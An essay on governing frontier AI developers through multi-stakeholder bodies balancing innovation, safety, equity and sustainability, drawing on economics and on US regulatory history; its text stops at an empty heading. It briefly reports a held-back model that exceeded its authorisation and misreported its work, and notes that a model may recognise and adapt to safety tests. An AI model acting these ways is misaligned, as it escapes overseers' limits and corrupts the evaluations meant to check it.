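# Governing AI developers through multi-stakeholder bodies with several goals

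## What a multi-stakeholder body is and where it could stand in relation to an AI developer

In multi-stakeholder governance, the groups that an organisation affects hold seats on a body that helps to steer it. Such a body would give these groups a part in the decisions of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models and decide when and how to release them. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer's stakeholders are the groups that its decisions affect or that can affect its decisions, such as staff, investors, users, governments and people who live near its data centres.

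Proposals for multi-stakeholder bodies often add that a developer should pursue several goals at once, typically innovation, safety, equity and sustainability, instead of maximising a single metric, such as profit or a safety score, in every decision. Most experience with both ideas comes from older industries. Governments have at various times asked the overseers of nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil to weigh growth against danger, and have put people from outside the field on the bodies that oversee embryo research.

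In the summer of 2026, the heads of three rival developers each published a plan for outside control of "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency able to block a release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States. Agreeing that outsiders should test models does not settle which outsiders should hold seats or what they should consider besides danger.

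### Seats, and what passes for them

A multi-stakeholder body is a standing body in which several stakeholder groups hold seats and take part in decisions. "Standing" means that it continues to exist after any one question is settled. Its powers may be binding, so that the developer must obey, or advisory, so that the developer may refuse. Its mandate, the goals and tasks set out in its founding document, determines which issues it may take up.

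In a public consultation, a company or ministry collects views and then decides alone, so the people consulted have no seat. Much of what is called "multi-stakeholder" is closer to this than to shared decision-making. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference to which companies, universities and standards bodies contributed, gives each group a job. Governments set rules and coordinate, businesses test their models and keep records, research institutions verify, and the public, users and civil society report harms and take part in "public oversight". The report divides these duties according to each actor's actual control over models, access to information and capacity to respond. This is a sensible way to allocate work, but it means that people who are affected by a model and don't control it will tend to end up supplying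 information to those who decide.

Members of an expert panel hold their seats because of what they know. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, for example, had 39 experts from around the world and produced two reports, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). An economist on such a panel speaks as an economist, whereas a delegate of the users or the staff speaks for a group, which may be able to replace a delegate who serves it badly. The line can blur in practice, since whoever picks a panel may also try to balance it by region or profession. But a mix of professions alone does not make a body multi-stakeholder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's Safety Advisory Group as cross-functional, yet all its members are OpenAI leaders, so the group represents only one stakeholder.

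The same is largely true of industry self-regulation, where companies hold the seats. The six firms that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. They compete fiercely, but they have similar interests in how much a safety rule should cost them. A more formal version is the self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for it, often under a public agency. It becomes a multi-stakeholder body only if people from outside the industry also get seats.

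In an ordinary government regulator, decisions are made by officials who apply a statute and answer to a minister, a president or a legislature. These officials may consult every stakeholder at length, but they make the decisions, and the public holds them accountable indirectly, through elections. A regulator could also be a multi-stakeholder body if a legislature reserved places on the regulator's board for users or workers.

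### Several goals, several groups

A designer can choose how many interests a board represents separately from how many goals it pursues, though people often conflate the two. For example, a board that seats ten interests can apply a single metric.

Anthropic comes close to the case of many goals and few groups. It is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance profit with a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's registration statement for public investors, its share structure lets an independent trust elect a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors. The directors must consider users and people whose jobs the models may change, but these groups have no board seats or votes of their own.

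Conversely, a body can have several stakeholder groups but only one goal, like a factory safety committee on which managers and workers track only the number of injuries. An AI equivalent would be a council of staff, investors, users and officials whose mandate was to approve any model that scored above a fixed mark on a safety test. Its members could argue about little except the test and the mark.

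Adding goals helps when a metric leaves out something important. Adding groups addresses a different problem, which is that judges favour themselves. Directors can write "equity" into a charter and then decide, on their own, that they have achieved it. Either change can be made without the other. A mixed board of investors, employees with shares and paying customers might well agree to put speed above everything, because all of them gain from it. Evidence for broad duties, such as a finding that companies with a public-benefit purpose behave better, would therefore not be evidence for shared seats, or vice versa.

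### What the four goals mean for a developer

**Innovation** means creating new capabilities and getting them into use. One measure of it is delay, the number of days between a model being ready and the public being able to use it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) records two such delays from the summer of 2026, both under government pressure: a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a two-week period in which only approved organisations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Delay is easy to count, but this measure counts every day as a loss, even days that keep a faulty model away from the public.

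Innovation and safety conflict most plainly over when to release a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Astra had improved on laziness. The conflict was partly within the product itself, because the persistence that makes a model useful for long tasks can also lead it to exceed its instructions.

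Another candidate measure of innovation is the pace at which models improve, but an increase that counts as success under an innovation goal can count as a danger under a safety goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, includes a danger threshold for a doubling of the rate of AI progress, meaning as much progress in one year as the earlier trend would give in two. The threshold applies if the automation of AI research plausibly explains much of the increase.

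**Safety** means keeping models from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or by acting against their developer's intentions. The worst harms would be rare or unprecedented, so people count tests instead of waiting to count harms. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments of models, some of them unreleased, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That figure measures effort, and it would be the same even if every model tested were dangerous.

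Safety conflicts with both innovation and equity in decisions about open weights. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Publishing them lets a small company or a poorly funded university build on work it could never afford to repeat. But the developer can't recall the model once it is published, and people with bad intentions can strip out its safeguards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose releasing models in phases, based on their capabilities and the risk of misuse, and keeping records of downstream use. The decision then becomes who gets the model and when, rather than whether to release it. This is probably an improvement, though some people still have to wait for access.

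**Equity** means a fair distribution of access to models, the money they make and the burdens they impose. One could measure how fairly the money is distributed by the share of a developer's ownership that serves the public. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026), Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholder approval, which together with earlier pledges by founders and employees brings the portion dedicated to public benefit to roughly 20%. This share doesn't measure who can use the models, which would need something like the price of a standard task as a share of local income.

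Decisions about pricing and access can set equity against the other goals. High prices help fund the next model but shut out poorer users. Restricting access may keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but it favours those who are approved. De Mooy notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, the criteria for choosing approved organisations were not published. Rules can also favour some developers over others. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the US government privately drew up its framework for testing frontier models, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If only large companies have read the testing rules, those rules may make models safer but also make it harder for anyone else to build them.

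**Sustainability** means keeping the use of energy, water, land and materials to a level that neighbours and later generations can bear. The obvious measure is the electricity a developer's data centres use in a year and the emissions from generating it. The choice between a total and a rate matters because electricity per task can fall while total use rises, and a company free to choose its metric will prefer the one that falls.

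The conflict arises over where to put data centres and how to power them. A developer can get its next model sooner by burning gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, but the people living nearby then breathe the exhaust. Equity also suffers if the developer chose the site for its cheap land and weak local opposition. Of the four goals, this one has the least influence on current arrangements for frontier models. According to National Law Review's summary, the White House Accord singles out cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by themselves. Anthropic likewise limits its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate policies and research.

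### Inside, beside, across or above

A body can stand in one of four positions relative to a developer, and its position largely determines what it can see and whom it can bind.

A multi-stakeholder body can sit inside the company, as a board or staff committee. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that its Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, has the authority to delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. An internal body has good access to the facts, but it is also close to the people it is supposed to restrain.

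A multi-stakeholder body can be a separate entity with defined legal powers over the AI developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, can appoint a majority of the company's directors, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

Neither position gives the body any authority over rival developers. Anthropic's policy illustrates the problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version drops that commitment for the most demanding measures. The company argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe as a result. This argument may be self-serving, since it also lets the company keep selling, but if it is right,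 it applies to every trust and board committee attached to a single firm. Anthropic concludes that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

An industry-wide body would cover several rival developers at once. The regular meetings of the Accord's signatories are a loose current example, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would be a much firmer one.

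A public authority stands above the companies and can compel all of them if a legislature gives it the power. The nearest US example is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is a weak example because in May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted, and its tests relied on voluntary agreements. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to answer informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

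None of these four examples is a multi-stakeholder body by the definition above, because each currently draws on only one group. Directors sit on the first, trustees chosen for their expertise sit on the second, companies attend the third and officials run the fourth. A body with mixed membership could occupy any of these four positions.

### Who decides on a release in December 2026

The developer's own executives mostly decide whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then share it with the board and the trust. But the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

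Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees the result. The company has since tightened the steps before that decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it goes to the public.

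The limits of the US government's influence over AI developers are hard to state. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. Officials finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is voluntary, but the government used an export control order to force the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models. De Mooy argues that the process as a whole rested on official pressure and on the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

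The Accord's six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These pledges are also voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

A company made the largest recent decision about releases. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Under its present rules, Anthropic will also decide when to resume, subject to whatever the government asks of it before the next release.

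## Why judge a developer by several goals, and why some say it must be one

Before Anthropic resumes releasing its most advanced models, it will have to judge whether its safety measures have caught up with them. The simplest way would be to set a pass mark on one test, which would also let outsiders check the decision. But a test score is only a stand-in for safety, and a developer can raise the score without making the model any safer.

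This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law is that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) credits David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with separating four mechanisms behind the law, and all four could spoil a safety score. If a company tests twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the top score, that score is probably partly luck, so the model's true safety is likely to be lower. A test that could tell safe models from unsafe ones when models were weaker may not work on much stronger ones. A score can also track safety without causing it. If careful teams happen to write long risk reports, ordering every team to write long reports won't make their models safer. The fourth mechanism, the only one that involves anything like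 cheating, is that the staff or the model itself may learn to recognise the test and adapt to it.

The law still applies when there are four measures instead of one, since each measure can go wrong in the same ways. The stronger arguments for several goals come from formal models of what happens to things nobody measures.

### Rewarding what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary. The standard economic model supported the case for test-based pay because it assumed each worker had only one task.

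In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The worker puts more effort into a task until the fatigue or tedium of doing more would outweigh the extra pay. If two tasks are equally tiring, so that only total effort matters to the worker, the worker spends each hour on the task with the higher bonus. If the employer can't measure one of the tasks, it can't carry a bonus, and the worker spends every hour on the other task if that one does. To get some effort on both, the employer has to pay no bonus on either.

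Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some of these. The best contract is a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. A builder who disliked every hour of work would do none for a flat fee.

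The best bonus isn't always zero. More generally, its size depends on B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one. The fraction is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit added to the measured one. The more the two tasks compete for attention, the smaller the bonus should be. If work on one makes the other easier, as when drilling the basics makes it easier to teach reasoning, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger.

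Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on why electronics firms employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent sales representatives in others. The best predictor of employing staff was the difficulty of measuring what each person sold. This is only a correlation, and other explanations are possible, but we would expect it if firms avoid strong rewards when performance is hard to measure.

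For an AI developer, the measured task might be shipping a model on time and the unmeasured one making it safe, since successful safety work shows up mainly as harm that doesn't happen. Large bonuses for meeting release dates would draw effort away from safety. A safety bonus would help only as far as the company could measure safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. It can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone whose pay depends much less on results. The second remedy is a reason, even for a company with only these two goals, to keep the people who review a model's safety separate from those who earn bonuses for launching it.

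### What happens to a goal that the metric omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replace the worker with a machine. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine is given an objective that covers only some of them, and it maximizes that objective. Because resources are limited, past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. It lowers the omitted attributes because nothing in the objective protects them. If the machine settles at any final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level.

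This is not always a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it is one. Name any level of welfare, however low, and the machine will eventually take the person below it if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of welfare, the set of achievable states that are at least that good is compact, which means closed and bounded.
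- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. An attribute with a high floor limits the damage.

When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on which attributes the designer included or how the machine searches for improvements. The first condition tends to hold under diminishing returns, when each further gain in an attribute adds less welfare for the resources it uses.

In their illustration, a company that recommends content has four goals: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The company tells its system to maximise revenue and engagement, the two easiest to measure. Welfare rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair. A board that looked only at the first results would conclude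 that the metric was working.

A simpler calculation shows why spreading effort can be better. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide among innovation, safety, equity and sustainability, and welfare is the sum of the square roots of the effort devoted to each. Putting everything into one goal gives √10, or 3.16. An even split gives 4 × √2.5, or 6.32, which is twice as much, because each extra unit of effort devoted to a goal adds less welfare than the one before.

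The example assumes that returns are known, equal across goals and diminishing. The comparison changes when these assumptions do.

| How effort produces welfare | All ten units on one goal | 2.5 units on each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Square roots, all goals equal | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| Square roots, favoured goal counts triple | 9.49 | 9.49 |
| Constant returns, all goals equal | 10 | 10 |
| Increasing returns (squares), all goals equal | 100 | 25 |

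If one goal counts three times as much as each of the others, splitting effort evenly does no better than putting it all into that goal. The best division is 7.5 units for the important goal and about 0.83 for each of the rest, which gives 10.95. So several goals can deserve some effort without deserving equal effort, and finding the right division requires knowing the weights. Returns also don't always diminish. For example, half of a containment system may be worth much less than half as much as a whole one.

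Small errors in the weights can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that can either stay at a stepping stone or move on to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the machine must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective gives the stepping stone even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the machine gets the highest average score by staying at the stepping stone for ever. The example is constructed to produce this result, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A developer that values revenue as a means of paying for research could similarly end up pursuing revenue for its own sake.

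How much of this applies to companies is debatable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes optimisation taken to its limit, whereas a company is constrained by its employees' energy, its lawyers' caution and the law. These constraints probably keep most companies well short of the worst case. They may weaken as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which can optimise for a target much more intensively than a department can.

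Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that are also relevant to designing a governing body. The first is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain, though they concede that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The second is for people to watch the results and keep changing the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The second remedy supports having a standing body that can revise its measures and meets often enough to keep up. A council that reviewed its metrics once a year would be poorly placed to oversee a company that released a new model every two months.

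### The case for a single objective

Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires an objective with a single value. He also argues that managers who must serve several goals, with no rule for trading them off, can't be held accountable for any of them, because they can explain a failure on one as necessary for success on another.

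Suppose a developer can release a model now, scoring 8 on innovation and 4 on safety, or wait, scoring 5 on innovation and 7 on safety. Executives who have promised to pursue both goals can defend either choice. If a point of safety is worth two points of innovation, waiting scores higher, 19 to 16. If it is worth half a point, releasing scores higher, 10 to 8.5. An outsider can work out which choice the executives should have made only if they have committed to a rate of exchange between the two goals. Otherwise the outsider can only ask whether they considered both, and they would presumably say yes whichever option they chose.

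Jensen also argues that the objective should be total market value. He says two centuries of economics imply that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximises this value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities (harms or benefits to people outside a transaction). These conditions make the claim hard to apply to AI developers. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who never bought anything from the developer, and only a few companies can train the most capable models.

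One could keep profit as the metric but correct how it is measured. Saïd Business School's *Stakeholder versus shareholder capitalism*, an account of a debate at Oxford, records a proposal to calculate profits so that companies pay to remedy the damage they cause and gain nothing from creating problems. This could work fairly well for the exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines, but it would work badly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and might be impossible to remedy.

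So Jensen's logical point is stronger than his case for market value. It is also compatible with the mathematical models used to argue for several goals. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer has a single measure of value that depends on several tasks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, the person has a single welfare function that depends on several attributes. Both models are reasons to reject a metric that omits part of what matters, but they don't support giving someone four goals without stating how the goals relate.

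### What executives did with broader duties

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), two Harvard legal scholars, support the accountability objection with evidence in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. They say they care about the harm companies do to workers, communities and the environment, but they want laws and taxes to prevent it rather than relying on executives to do so voluntarily. They argue that shareholders can at least judge an executive who answers only to them, whereas claiming to serve everyone gives an executive an excuse to resist shareholders without giving the other groups a vote or a right to sue.

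Bebchuk and Tallarita examined a pledge that the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, issued in August 2019. The signatories promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. When Bebchuk and Tallarita asked 173 of the companies who had approved the decision to sign, 48 answered, and 47 of those named the chief executive rather than the board. Boards normally approve major changes, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the executives didn't expect the pledge to change much. The low response rate weakens this evidence, but the Roundtable's own president largely conceded the point when he told the *Financial Times* that most signatories believed they were already running their companies this way.

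Official company documents suggest the same thing. Of the twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board, ten amended their governance guidelines in the following year, and nine of these did not change their statement of purpose. The tenth added a sentence that treated attention to other groups as a way of benefiting shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita, quoted in Stuttaford's *‘Stakeholder Capitalism’ a Sham?*, later found that almost 100 signatories had updated their guidelines by the end of 2020, generally without raising the status of other groups. No company tied its directors' pay to the interests of other groups.

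These findings are about companies' written guidelines, and a company could treat its workers better without rewriting them. Evidence about companies' decisions is more telling. Many American states have "constituency statutes", which let directors consider groups besides shareholders when someone offers to buy the company. Bebchuk and Tallarita, with Kobi Kastiel, studied the terms of more than 100 acquisitions under these statutes. Corporate leaders bargained for gains for shareholders and themselves, but generally not for employees, suppliers, communities or the environment. The researchers found no difference between rules that allowed directors to consider other groups and rules that required it.

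The statutes also show how vague such duties can be. Of the 32 in force at the end of 2019, 31 mentioned employees and 31 customers, but only two mentioned the environment. Fourteen let directors consider anything else they thought relevant. Managers helped lobby for these laws during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s and 1990s, when a duty to other groups gave them grounds for rejecting bids that might have led to them losing their jobs.

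Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that promises of this kind delay real protection. Writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, they suggest that companies may make such promises partly to reduce the pressure for regulation (Bebchuk and Tallarita 2021). One could suspect the same of voluntary commitments by AI developers, although a company can also make a promise because it wants to keep it.

Mayer (2020), in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, replies that boards exist to make hard judgments. Boards that serve only shareholders must still make them, because shareholders differ in their appetite for risk, their patience and what they want besides money. He also compares a policy that brings enormous benefits to employees or the environment with one that brings them nothing but earns shareholders a dollar more. A strict rule of shareholder value requires the second policy. The example is artificial,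 but it shows that a single clear metric can lead to a choice hardly anyone would accept.

Mayer also replies that Bebchuk and Tallarita describe executives in a system where pay, takeovers and the law all reward serving shareholders. These executives unsurprisingly put shareholders first, which is little evidence of how they would behave under different rules. He is right that the evidence is limited. The acquisitions show that a broader duty is weak when every other incentive stays the same, but not what would happen if, say, employees or users elected some of the directors.

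Bebchuk and Tallarita do consider that change, but they offer arguments rather than data. They ask how many seats each group should get, how millions of scattered customers would choose a representative, and what would stop a majority from ignoring the directors of any one group. These practical difficulties may be easier to solve in some companies than in others. The prediction that directors will favour shareholders is also less certain for Anthropic, where an independent trust can elect most of the board, than for a company whose shareholders elect all of it.

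The two sides disagree least about accountability. Mayer argues that a company can state its purposes and measure each in its own units, such as tonnes of carbon, rather than in money, and that managers must then answer for meeting each target. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that outsiders could rarely tell whether managers had struck a fair balance, and that courts would not second-guess them. Both can be right, because their objection applies in full if managers may trade one target against another, but not if each target is a hard limit that no gain elsewhere can excuse missing. An outsider then needs only to check whether the company met it.

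### One power and several targets

Even a body with clear goals may lack the means to achieve them. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen counted equations and unknowns to work out when a government can reach a set of economic targets. Under the rule named after him, reaching several independent targets requires at least as many independent instruments, which are things the policymaker can set, such as a tax rate. Two instruments that move every target in the same proportions count as one.

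When a policymaker has several targets but only one instrument, each target requires its own setting, and those settings match only by chance. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* applies this to a central bank that controls only an interest rate. In the model, a bank that adds an employment target to its inflation target generally misses both.

A body that can only approve or refuse a release is in a similar position. Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test, each week of further work adds 5 points, and the body wants a score of 80. It must hold the model back for four weeks. If it also wants small companies to have access within two weeks, no release date will satisfy both aims. And if it wants to limit the electricity used in training, changing the release date won't help, because the developer has already used the electricity.

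The rule is less restrictive than it may look because it applies to hitting exact targets. If the goals are minimum standards, one setting can satisfy several of them. If the small companies had been willing to wait six weeks, any release between the fourth and sixth weeks would have been acceptable. A body can also accept a compromise that falls short on every goal, as long as someone has decided how much each shortfall matters.

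The body could also ask for more instruments. If it could attach conditions to its approval, such as stronger safeguards, earlier access for some users or terms for small companies, it could pursue safety and access at the same time. One body need not hold every instrument, so the decision about electricity, which must come before training begins, could perhaps be left to the authority that licenses power plants. But more instruments won't reconcile goals that conflict by definition. Tinbergen notes that the aims of a policy may contradict one another, and a body that must both publish a model's weights and keep them secret needs a different mandate.

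### Goals that outsiders can check

The formal models give good reasons not to judge an AI developer by profit, speed or a safety score alone. Doing so is more dangerous when the incentive is stronger and when the omitted goals can be harmed more. The models don't establish that the goals should be these four, that they deserve equal weight or that stakeholders should choose them.

Jensen shows that a list of goals can't settle conflicts between them. Bebchuk and Tallarita add evidence that executives with broad discretion and ordinary incentives tend to use that discretion to benefit shareholders and themselves. Neither objection rules out a mandate with several goals if the mandate also states how much of one goal the developer may give up for another, or which minimums it must always meet. If a charter only listed innovation, safety, equity and sustainability, a developer could justify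 an early release as innovation, a late one as safety, and a high price as necessary to fund both.

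## What happens when one body must both promote and police a technology

The simplest case of a body with competing goals is an agency with a dual mandate, which must promote an industry while controlling its dangers. The United States gave agencies dual mandates in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and later took away part of each agency's mandate. None of these agencies reserved seats for other stakeholders, so their history is evidence about combining goals rather than about sharing power.

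### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy as far as national security and public health and safety allowed. Safety was therefore a legal limit on promotion, but the commission itself decided what counted as safe, and it needed companies to build reactors to succeed.

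In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about thirty miles from Detroit. The commission's own advisory committee on safety reported that there wasn't enough evidence to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the evidence could be gathered before the reactor started operating. Some of the fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

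The commission's reputation suffered more in the early 1970s from a dispute over emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor's fuel from melting if the normal cooling fails. At public hearings, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the systems would work as well as the commission assumed. Critics could now argue that the agency vouching for the reactors was also promoting them.

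Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. But the NRC inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff and rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. The accident also led the industry to set up its own inspection body.

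### Aviation

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. The two duties conflicted when safety measures cost airlines money. For example, federal accident investigators urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in a common type of cargo hold, but the FAA declined, largely because it judged the cost too high for the expected benefit.

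In May 1996 a fire broke out in such a hold on ValuJet Flight 592, fed by oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider making ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline, requalify for its certificate.

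It's hard to say how much of this was due to the dual mandate, since an agency responsible only for safety might also have compared the cost of smoke detectors with the number of lives they would save. Congress nevertheless made safety the highest priority later that year and cut back the promotional duty, but did not remove it completely. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) cites the law as it stood in 2000, which still required the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

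The change moved the FAA towards a priority order, a ranking in which a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are satisfied. Reordering an agency's goals is less disruptive than splitting the agency, but it doesn't make a regulator independent of the industry. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the plane. Whatever its mandate, a regulator that lacks the staff or knowledge to check a complex product will rely on the manufacturer.

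### Offshore oil

Before 1982, one agency handled offshore oil leases until companies signed them, and another supervised the drilling and collected the money due. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reports that investigators blamed poor coordination between the two for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue each year. In 1982, the Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service to fix the problems caused by this split, and made it responsible for leasing the seabed, regulating drilling and collecting the revenue.

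In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a spill of several million barrels of oil. About a month later, before investigators had established the causes, the department announced that it would break up the service because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue.

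The popular explanation was that the service had gone easy on oil companies because it collected money from them. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a Harvard dissertation that later became a book, finds little evidence for this. Most of the revenue staff worked in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had their own chain of command and computer systems. Before the spill, critics had complained that the revenue and drilling staff worked together too little.

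The leasing and safety staff, on the other hand, shared regional offices and relied on each other's work, so a push for more drilling could affect regulation much more easily. Carrigan shows that Congress did push. Regulation was a main subject of more than 20 congressional hearings in the service's first 13 years, but of only one in the next 15. The budget also shifted towards leasing. The leasing programme lost $29 million relative to the regulatory programme in the service's first 14 years, but from 1996 to 2009 its increases were almost $5 million larger.

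Carrigan concludes that political pressure largely explains why the service became more cooperative with oil companies. A separate safety agency would probably have faced some of this pressure too, since Congress would also have controlled its budget.

### Which goal an agency neglects

Biber, a legal scholar at Berkeley, explains how an agency can favour one goal over others even if its staff are honest and want what Congress wants. His account builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers who neglect whatever their employer can't measure. Congress rewards agencies with money and wider powers and punishes them with budget cuts and unpleasant hearings, but it can only respond to results it can see. Biber predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure.

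His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting water and wildlife. Observers have long accused it of favouring timber. The timber that leaves a forest is easy to measure, but rare animals are often secretive and hard to survey. The three agencies with dual mandates have the same problem, because licensed reactors, airline passengers and barrels of oil are much easier to count than prevented accidents.

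This kind of neglect doesn't require capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interest it is supposed to oversee. Preventing officials from taking jobs in the industry, for example, would do little about it. Biber considers several other remedies:

- Congress can make the most important trade-offs itself, but it delegates decisions to agencies precisely because it lacks the time.
- It can order the agency to find better measures of the neglected goal, though staff whose careers depend on the main goal may resist.
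- It can split the agency, which is difficult when the goals involve the same land, companies or decisions.
- It can give a second agency the right to comment on the first agency's decisions, or even to block them.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service plays a strong version of this last role. Other federal agencies must consult it before doing anything that might harm an endangered species, and private groups can sue to enforce the law. Biber expects a second agency to protect the neglected goal better when it can block decisions than when it can only comment, but also to cause more delay and litigation.

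### How regulators with several jobs perform

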